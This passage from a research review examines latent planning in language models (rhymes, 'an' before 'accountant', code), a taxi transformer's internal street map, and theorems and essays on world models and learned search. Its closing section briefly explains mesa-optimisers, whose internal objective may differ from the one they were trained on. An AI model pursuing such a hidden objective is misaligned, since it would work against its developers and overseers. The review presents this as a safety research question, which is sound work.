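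Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) further object that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the result because the model is closed. The later studies therefore use open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

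### Two conditions for a hidden plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rabbit example into a definition. A model engages in latent planning, meaning planning that it doesn't write out, if it has an internal representation of a future word that does two things:

1. It causes the model to write that word at least two positions later (forward planning).
2. It causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning).

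The first condition excludes future words that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. For example, a probe could predict several numbers ahead in a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but that model doesn't need to plan.

The second condition excludes answers that the model merely computes early. Suppose a model is writing "The capital of Texas is Austin", and a representation of "Austin" is already active at the word "Texas". Removing that representation might stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the word in between.

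This definition is weaker than the one Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban, because it doesn't require the model to evaluate a plan by predicting its consequences. A model that meets both conditions performs look-ahead. The two candidates in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that it might also evaluate plans, but no one has shown that it predicts how each line would turn out before it chooses.

### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

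The simplest test requires a model to plan only one word past the next one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Only the largest did as well on "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

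A second task shows that the smaller models can fail even when they are able to find the answer. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the next word should be "is", because one dog remains. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction, but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it had correctly done so before. Multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed to write it. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they have the beginnings of the same mechanism. These models had far fewer relevant features active when they failed than when they succeeded. The interventions had almost no effect on "a", which the models seem to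 write by default.

The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To check, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features again while holding all other features fixed. The benefit largely disappeared, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped, so much of the effect must pass through other features. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but the researchers argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1" in a sentence about dogs.

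Maar and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in all 23 open models they tested, which were Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart" and recorded the average activations at the end of questions that lead to each answer. They then added the difference between the averages to the activations for a new question, a method called steering. Steering from "eye" to "heart" made the models answer "heart" more often and shifted the article from "an" towards "a".

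This need not contradict Hanna and Ameisen's results for small models, because Maar and colleagues measured a shift in how often each article appears, and a model can show that shift without reliably choosing the right article. Their method is also less specific, since the average difference between "eye" questions and "heart" questions contains everything that differs between them, possibly including preparation for the article itself. Steering therefore can't show that the planned noun caused the article. The tests on individual features come closer to showing this.

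### A rhyme at the end of a line

Writing a rhyme requires planning further ahead. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They then searched for features that pointed towards a specific future word. Suppressing such a feature early also had to change the next word and at least one word in between, and remove the future word from the text.

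No feature passed both tests. Features that promote "habit" had a causal effect only at the last step. The model's circuit for that step combined features for sounds such as "et" with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases like "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues conclude that this model improvised the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues reached a different conclusion for the models they tested. They steered from one rhyme sound to another by computing, for example,

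$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

where $\bar{x}_{\text{pain}}$ is the average of the activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain", and $\bar{x}_{\text{sick}}$ is the average for "sick". Adding $s$ at the end of a first line that rhymes with "sick" makes the model more likely to end the second line with a "pain" rhyme. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

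To test for backward planning, researchers removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. In the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick", for example, if the words before "trick" prepare for the rhyme, the model should choose an "-ick" word more often than chance even without seeing the first line. All the models beat chance. When the models were steered towards a new rhyme, their second lines led to it about as reliably as unsteered lines led to the original one.

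Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning in Qwen3. The largest model they tested produced a correct rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines, or about 80% if only the vowel had to match. When they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

They then took second lines written with and without this change, removed the last words, and had the steered model complete them. It was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the different words it had written under steering did not make that rhyme more likely.

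The features suggest how Qwen3 rhymes without much planning. Near the end of the second line, features that respond to the approaching end become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings in the rhyme sound just before the model writes the rhyming word. In a minority of couplets, the model chose a specific word slightly earlier. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

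### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the planned word at the line break rather than at the word it had to rhyme with. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyme that the model would write. Probes at the line break did much better than probes that predicted a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, a distance similar to that between the line break and the rhyme. The researchers also tested whether the line break held more information than the next position. The advantage of the line break grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest. In the other two families, it was clearly above zero in the largest models but not in the small ones.

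They then tested whether the models use this information. One pair of first lines differed only in its last word, "fright" or "fear". The researchers copied activations from the "fear" line into a run on the "fright" line, at one position at a time, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the average over five such pairs when they copied all layers at once:

| Model | Copied at the last word (%) | Copied at the line break (%) |
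|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In this model, copying a single layer at the last word worked well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. The effect of copying at the line break rose at about the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33. By then, the model has apparently moved the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The peak is uncertain because there were only five pairs of lines, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%.

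Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry out most of this transfer. To isolate them, Ma and Rui changed only the last word's activations and recorded what the heads would then send to the line break. When they inserted these outputs into an otherwise unchanged run, the model switched rhymes 57% of the time, or 90% of the 63% peak. Replacing the output of any one head, or of randomly chosen sets of heads, had no measurable effect.

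Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break has a strong effect in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In Gemma2 9B, they identified two attention heads that draw information from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. Replacing the outputs of these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. The heads attend to the first line throughout the second, but usually affect word choice only towards the end of the second line.

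### Why the tests disagree

The studies use similar words for different requirements:

| Study | What must be represented | What must change in the text | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | A specific future word | The next word, a word in between and the future word | No planning in Gemma-2-2B |
| Maar and colleagues | A rhyme sound | The rhyme, and the words that lead to it | Planning in all 23 models |
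| Hanna and Ameisen | A future word or rhyme sound | The rhyme, and words that make it easier to reach | Mostly forward planning in Qwen3 |
| Ma and Rui | A rhyme sound at the line break | The rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |

Planning a sound differs from planning a specific word. Gemma-2-2B had features for the sound of the rhyme, but these don't count under a criterion that requires a specific word. A model that prepares for any word ending in "-ight" could therefore pass the test by Maar and colleagues but fail the one by Nainani and colleagues.

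The disagreement over Qwen3 probably has more to do with how sensitive the tests are. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model completed the second. This pushed the model strongly toward the new rhyme, whatever the earlier words of the second line were, so a small contribution from those words would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, leaving the words of the second as the only clue.

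However, their test doesn't show how early the model planned. The words "sun and" lead naturally to "rain", even if the model chose "rain" only three words before the end of the line. In the four couplets where Maar and colleagues examined the mechanism, the steered and unsteered versions differed only in the last two to five words. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's examples of phrases such as "in the night". The combined evidence supports the claim that many open models plan a final phrase, but gives little support for the claim that they plan a whole line.

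In the location test, replacing "fright" with "fear" at the last word of the first line changes what the model has to rhyme with, so an improvising model would also switch rhymes. If a model relies on the line break instead, it has moved the rhyme information there before starting the second line. But Ma and Rui did not measure whether that information changes the words before the rhyme, so their result for Gemma-3-27B doesn't establish backward planning. The low numbers for the other models don't rule it out either, because a model could start preparing for a rhyme in the middle of the line.

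### Plans in computer code

Programs also contain early words that make sense only because of later ones. Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had solved. The model planned in some cases and improvised in others, sometimes switching between the two from one token to the next.

In one exercise, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. It started its program with `digits`, and a feature active just before this already pointed towards `sort`, the command it would write next. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model started with `max_num =` instead, never sorted the digits and failed the exercise.

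Other examples are less convincing. In the exercise on tetrahedral numbers, a sequence with a known formula, the formula contains the factor $n+2$. The criteria classified a first-layer feature at the word "find", about 160 tokens before the formula, as a plan to write the "2". The network has done only one round of attention by that layer, so it seems unlikely to have chosen a formula yet. Suppressing the feature made the model stop using the formula, but this shows only that the feature matters somewhere in the computation. The feature for `sort` was in layer 17 of 26, so the network had many more layers in which to work out what the program needs.

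### Does planning grow with size?

In the Qwen3 models, both kinds of planning improved with size, and forward planning developed first. But size alone doesn't determine the mechanism, since Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Differences between tasks also suggest that models acquire separate planning abilities rather than one general procedure. In Gemma2 9B, for example, the heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to answering questions.

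Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways to reduce its error, and that it does so first where planning helps most. This would explain why models learn to plan when choosing "an" before they learn to plan rhymes in couplets. A model that has already worked out "accountant" has a lower error on the next token, "an". In a couplet, knowing the rhyme helps only a little in predicting most of the words before it, because many other words would also fit.

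They also point out that training on existing text protects a model from its own mistakes. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, and the model can go on to predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text would have to continue from "a", which may put more pressure on it to plan. The Qwen3 experiments don't test this explanation.

Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions, which have learned only to predict text. On the Python exercises, base Gemma-2-2B did as well as the instruction-trained version on the improvised cases but worse on those that involved planning. The base model still showed signs of planning, so instruction training appears to have improved an existing ability.

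### Newer models

All of these models are smaller or older than the frontier models of October 2026. Research on the internals of somewhat newer ones comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. It introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute

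$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at position $t$ in that layer, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list in the last layer at position $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later position. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list changes the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word. The logit lens from the chess experiments leaves out $J_\ell$, which makes it less reliable in earlier layers.

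In one couplet, the first line ended with "into the night", and the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". The researchers then swapped the amounts of "fight" and "light" in the activations and left everything else unchanged. The line now ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

The change from "coming" to "morning" is important because backward planning requires a word before the rhyme to change too. A change in the rhyme alone would be unsurprising, since the lens selects directions that affect future words. However, this single example doesn't show how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 plans its rhymes. Because the changed word comes immediately before the rhyme, the example also doesn't show that the planned word shaped the whole line.

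Gurnee and colleagues studied a related ability, using an unspoken intermediate step to answer a question. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model must first identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

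Claude Opus 4.5 also carried out several steps in one forward pass. Given $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, it answered 49, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in successively deeper layers. These steps lead to the next token, whereas in the couplet the model represents a word that it will write only after other words.

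## Does an accurate internal map make a good planner?

In *ALPINE*, the networks chose wrong steps because their stored tables were missing entries. A network can also choose wrong steps when its map is nearly complete.

Researchers can make three separate claims about a map inside a network: that they can read it, that the network uses it to choose moves, and that the network uses it well enough to reach its goals. The best-known evidence for the first two comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they changed those activations, the predicted moves changed as if the board had changed. But the network only had to name legal moves, not win games, so these results don't test the third claim.

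### A street map that looked incoherent

Taxi rides can test all three because each has a destination. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on rides through Manhattan. Each ride lists a starting intersection, a destination and a series of moves such as N, NW and E, and the network learns to predict the next move. As in *ALPINE*, it can learn the roads only from the routes. The most accurate network, trained on random walks through the city, made legal moves 99% of the time, meaning that a street led in the chosen direction.

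Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed a street map from the network's moves, and the result looked nothing like Manhattan. The network also did much worse when they forced the taxi away from its destination on three quarters of its moves. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

But a map we draw from a traveller's behaviour can be wrong even if the traveller's own map is right. Someone with a perfect map who mistakes one corner for another will try to turn into a street that isn't there. If we drew a map from that attempt, we would add a street that isn't on the traveller's map.

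### The map inside the taxi network

*World Modeling in Transformers* examines the activations of the network trained on random walks, which has 48 layers and 1,600 activations per position. For each intersection $v$, the researchers averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average:

$$u_v = \bar{h}_v - \bar{h}$$

This gives every intersection its own direction in the activations. They read the taxi's position on a new ride by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method identified the right intersection 99.7% of the time.

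The directions also contain information about the streets. The researchers applied the logit lens to them and recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. They then inserted one intersection's direction, gave the network a move, and checked which other direction grew the most to see where each street leads. That direction belonged to the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct direction was among the top five for 93.3%.

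For a causal test, they "teleported" the taxi. Suppose it is at X, one move from its destination. Another intersection, T, is also one move from the destination, but in a different direction. The researchers changed the activations at X to

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the network uses these directions to choose its moves, it should now make the move that would be right at T. It made that move in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% with the directions of random intersections and 0% without the change.

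The map shows which moves are legal, but not which of them lead towards the destination. The network gets that information from what the researchers call a goal compass, a pair of directions in the activations that encodes the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a bearing of their choice, the taxi followed it with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but among rides that started 18 to 32 moves from the destination, the share that reached it fell from 94% to 23%.

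Neither mechanism requires the network to represent a route. The network can score the legal moves at the current intersection and pick one that points toward the destination, so these results don't show planning as Bush and colleagues define it.

The taxi's routes also wind because a network trained on random walks learns to imitate them. The researchers found a single direction in the network's activations that controls how much the taxi wanders. Pushing the activations against this direction shortened the successful routes from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest possible length, but it also reduced the share of rides that ended at the destination from 94.7% to 88.6%.

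### Losing track of the position

Most of the illegal moves happen because the network's estimate of the taxi's position becomes inaccurate. At each move, the network updates this estimate using the positions it represented on recent moves, rather than recomputing it from the start of the ride. When the researchers erased those earlier positions on rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six positions restored accuracy to 91.7%.

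These estimates can go wrong because the directions overlap. The network represents 4,516 intersections, but 90% of the variation between their directions lies in only 244 dimensions. Suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 360, and a wrong intersection's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the true intersection's direction. The overlap gives the wrong intersection a reading of $0.65 \times 360 = 234$. The same dimensions contain noise that varies from move to move. If the noise adds more than 126 to that reading, the wrong intersection will score higher than the true one. With a signal of 500, the noise would have to add more than 175.

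Confusing two intersections is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If the network confuses two intersections that both allow only north and east, its next move will be legal either way. Recent positions can then correct its estimate of where it is.

The risk of an illegal move is greatest when the taxi has gone a long way and is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training. Training rides typically started nine moves from the destination, while the rides behind the reconstructed map started a median of 32 moves away. When the researchers generated similar rides, only 5.4% of the states came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, but those states accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. Distance to the destination seems to matter in itself, though nobody knows why. Replacing a nearby destination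 with a distant one, without changing the route so far, weakened the position signal in 86.5% of cases.

The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what was happening in the activations just before. They then removed the noise from the position dimensions, kept the signal for the true intersection, and measured how far the probability of an illegal move fell:

| Before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves (%) | Fall in illegal probability (%) |
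|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a fairly similar direction has the strongest reading | 25 | 80 |
| The true intersection has the strongest reading, but wrong ones also affect the move | 24 | 90 |
| A wrong intersection with an unrelated direction has the strongest reading | 29 | 63 |
| A signal to give up and stop the ride is active, along with strong noise | 16 | 74 |

In most of the remaining cases, the network gave illegal moves almost no probability, and one came up by chance.

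Detours cause the same problem. A single forced move didn't disturb the position signal any more than a move the network chose itself. But repeated forced moves keep the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, where the signal is weak.

Vafa and colleagues had also tested whether the network makes the same predictions after two different routes to the same intersection. It often didn't, which suggests that it did not represent the two endpoints as the same place. Yet the researchers could read the correct intersection at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes and moved the destination further away, the share of pairs that passed fell from 98% to 17%. The test result therefore depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is.

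Finally, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of completed detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The lost position therefore explains much of the failure, but the taxi still failed to complete more than a quarter of the detours. Either the added signal was too weak in those cases, or something else also went wrong.

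### Similar maps, different results

The same paper compares five networks. "Large" and "small" refer to the number of activations per position, 1,600 or 384.

| Training | Intersections read reliably (%) | Streets read correctly (%) | Rides without an illegal move (%) | Detours completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7 | 23.5 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| Shortest routes with noise | 17.1 | 12.2 | 74.7 | 0.2 |
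| Random walks, large | 99.6 | 89.2 | 91.5 | 63.1 |
| Random walks, small | 99.7 | 81.9 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| Random walks, small, also predicting its next internal state | 99.9 | 94.8 | 97.3 | 78.5 |

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for the two networks trained on shortest routes, since researchers could decode little of the map from them. Both networks had a working goal compass, so a network can have one without a good map.

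The large and small networks trained on random walks have maps of similar quality. The small one's is slightly worse on some measures, yet it completes more detours because it confuses intersections about a third as often. A good map seems to be needed for detours, but among networks that have one, performance depends on how reliably they keep track of their position. (With so few networks, the comparison can't separate every difference in size and training.)

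### Mazes written as text

Tests of language models also tend to infer a map from behaviour. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave mazes of 5×5 to 9×9 cells to Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat, none of them a frontier model by October 2026. They presented each maze either as a list of connected cells or as a grid of text characters showing walls and open paths. The table gives the percentage of mazes that Gemini solved:

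| Format and instructions | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, no reasoning requested | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| List, reasoning before the answer | 86 | 80 | 42 |
| Grid, no reasoning requested | 34 | 16 | 10 |
| Grid, reasoning before the answer | 34 | 16 | 14 |

With written reasoning, Claude and DeepSeek also did much better on lists than on grids, while GPT-5-mini did about equally badly on both. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to a particular format and don't build robust spatial world models. A model that turned both formats into the same internal map should do about equally well on both.

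However, the list states which cells connect, while the model has to work this out from the grid's rows of characters. The gap could therefore come from trouble reading the grid. The scoring also counted a path only if it exactly matched the reference solution, although the mazes contained loops and could have several valid routes.

In another test, the models answered four questions about distances in the same maze, and the fourth question repeated the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini recalculated the answer from scratch. DeepSeek and Claude gave much shorter answers the second time, and Claude sometimes referred to its earlier analysis. Li and colleagues see the recalculation as a failure to build up spatial knowledge, but a person with a good street map might also measure the same route twice. As they acknowledge, the models may represent the maze internally without using that representation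 consistently, and only examining the activations could show this.

### Does a good planner need a map?

The taxi network shows that a good map doesn't guarantee good navigation. An agent might also navigate well without a map. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models, because an agent can use the world itself as its model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that for a certain kind of agent, this is impossible. Their theorem makes four main assumptions:

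- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the chances of each outcome never change.
- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- It accepts goals made of several steps in order, and goals that offer a choice between such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
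- For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta = 0.2$, it achieves at least 80% of what a perfect agent would.

By a world model, they mean an estimate, for every action and every pair of states, of the probability $q$ that the action leads from the first state to the second. They show how to calculate this estimate, $\hat{q}$, from the agent's choices alone, with a limit on its error:

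$$|\hat{q} - q| \le \sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent that often fails must carry accurate information if it performs well, relative to the best possible, on deep enough goals.

### Ten pushes at a door

The proof works by making the agent bet on what will happen. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 30% of pushes and then falls shut again. We offer the robot two ways to succeed:

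- Press the left button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times.
- Press the right button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The first button press shows which outcome the robot is aiming for. The chances follow from the binomial distribution:

| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at most $k$ openings (%) | 15 | 38 | 65 | 85 |
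| Chance of more than $k$ openings (%) | 85 | 62 | 35 | 15 |
| Best button | Right | Right | Left | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at $k = 3$, so we estimate the probability as $3/10 = 0.3$. This estimate happens to be exact, but the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145 here, because ten pushes correspond to a goal of depth 21. With 1,000 pushes, the bound falls to 0.0145.

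An imperfect agent can switch at a different point. If $\delta = 0.4$, the robot may press left at $k = 2$, because a 38% chance is still more than 60% of the best available chance, which is 62%. We would then estimate 0.2.

The buttons indicate only the odds of the door opening because the pushes are the only source of failure. The robot can always get back to the door and has no deadline.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered the probabilities with low average error. The error shrank at the predicted rate as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

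The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To open a door with its next action, a robot needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful bounds on these probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices.

### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose at random or see only part of their environment. Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For an agent that chooses at random, the procedure uses whichever button the agent presses more often. This works only if $\delta$ is below one half. One of the two outcomes must occur, so a robot that flips a coin between the buttons succeeds half the time whatever the door does, and its choices give no information about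 the door.

The guarantee is also weaker if the robot may randomise. With ten pushes and $\delta = 0.2$, the maximum error rises from 0.16 to 0.37.

Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. For example, we could ask the robot to choose between one opening on the next push and several failures in a row. A perfect agent prefers three failures (34% likely) to one opening (30%), but prefers one opening to four failures (24%). These two choices place the probability of an opening between 0.28 and 0.32.

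The result for hidden states sounds stronger than it is, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and the agent has unlimited time, so after its first choice it can move at random until it happens to pass through the right state often enough. It may succeed without ever noticing. The agent needs to know the odds when it makes that first choice, but not where it is. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if slow success counted for less.

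### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities, but not that the agent stores them as a map or uses them to search. A lookup table that covers all the required goals would meet the theorem's conditions, so we could recover the probabilities from its answers even though it contains no separate map and never searches.

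The theorem also doesn't cover the taxi network, which accepts only a destination and can't be given a choice between compound goals. But the reasoning behind it helps explain why the two studies of that network disagreed. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure can underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly, whereas probes may still find the information. Vafa and colleagues drew their map from the behaviour of a network that often lost track of its position, so the map may also understate what the network knew.

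Richens and colleagues also argue that intervention tests risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a changed representation already assumes that it has a model. This objection is weak against the teleportation test, which could easily have failed and mostly did fail when the researchers used random intersections.

They also conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for training agents without an explicit model. The first conclusion follows if "model-free" means that the trained agent contains no model. But in reinforcement learning, the term usually describes how an agent is built and trained. The Sokoban agent is model-free in that sense, and it still learned part of the game's rules. The theorem doesn't show whether learning a model this way is easier than building one in.

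## Does gradient descent favour networks that search?

The Sokoban agent shows that training on reward can produce search. Similar training has also produced stored tables and rules of thumb, so whether gradient descent tends towards search is an open question. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave reasons why some tasks and training methods would favour search. Most of the evidence from trained networks came later. They did not claim that training would often produce search. They thought finely tuned rules of thumb were the better option for many networks of the time, and found it unclear how strongly realistic training methods select for search.

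"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is Greek for "below"), or learned optimiser. The distinction matters for safety because a learned optimiser's internal objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

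### Varied tasks and short descriptions

Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that good performance takes a certain amount of selection, which they measure in bits, with each bit halving the number of remaining possibilities. Gradient descent can do this selection in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it by searching while it runs.

Suppose there are $N$ situations and each needs a completely different response. Training has $P$ bits to spend. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search costs $f(x)$ of them, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

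$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The $x$ isn't divided by $N$ because the network can apply its whole search to whatever situation it is in. The paper gives no numbers, but we can try $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$:

| Situations | Bits per situation without search | Best $x$ | Bits per situation with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

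Search adds almost nothing with ten situations and does all the work with 1,000.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different response. If one rule of thumb works in most situations, training has to find it only once, so variety favours search only when no simple rule covers most of the examples. The ordinary random graphs that Saparov and colleagues used were varied, but a network trained on them didn't learn to handle larger lookaheads.

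The second argument is that a search program can be shorter than the solution it finds. Storing a 10,000-move route through a maze takes 20,000 bits, at two bits per move. A program that finds a route through any maze might be 500 characters long, or 4,000 bits. If training favours short descriptions, it could produce the search program even if it used only one maze.

The paper also lists reasons why this might not happen. Simple games such as tic-tac-toe don't need search. Pressure to run quickly favours rules worked out in advance. Gradient descent changes parameters in small steps, so it can miss a search procedure that reduces the error only once most of its parts are in place. This may have happened to the graph networks that got stuck on a plateau during training.

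### The cost of running a search

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objects that a short program can take a lot of computation to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort a list of ten items.

A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each pass. Vendrov imagines one with 50 steps in a row, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent looks for the parameters that give the lowest error within those limits. A network that uses some of its computation and memory to list and score plans has less left for better rules of thumb. The formula above leaves out this tradeoff, because it lets a network add search without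 giving up anything else while it runs.

Vendrov also argues that evolution is a misleading precedent. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, so evolution favours short descriptions. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so it has no such bottleneck. Hubinger and colleagues had already made this point about deep learning.

Vendrov allows that training might still produce search in tasks such as randomised mazes, where there are few regularities for a shortcut to exploit, and that it might also produce networks that pursue goals without searching. A thermostat, for example, acts on the difference between the current temperature and the desired one without comparing alternative actions.

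### Searching without listing every plan

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that efficient searches rarely list complete plans. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first find a free hour and then choose a store near wherever they will be, rather than compare thousands of complete trips. He defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it.

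One way to avoid long lists is to relax the problem by ignoring some of its constraints, then use the solution to the easier version as a guide. In a maze, we can ignore the walls. Suppose we have found a route of eight steps on a grid, and another exit is six columns and four rows from the goal. Even without walls, reaching the goal from that exit would take at least ten more steps, so we can rule it out without exploring it. The method works for any goal on the grid, so a network could learn it once and keep using it.

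Another way is to divide the problem into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, we can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from there to Seattle. A procedure that accepts any start and goal can solve these smaller problems too. Wentworth expects training to favour one reusable procedure like this over many specialised ones because it is more compact.

Vendrov accepted part of this in a comment on the essay. He considered general methods for producing heuristics a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks. He thought the argument from smaller problems was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, since a transformer would need a separate copy of the procedure for each use. This limitation matters less now that language models write long chains of thought.

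However, a network can learn the solution to a relaxed problem without learning to search. For example, the taxi network's goal compass doesn't account for the streets, and the network can follow it without planning a route.

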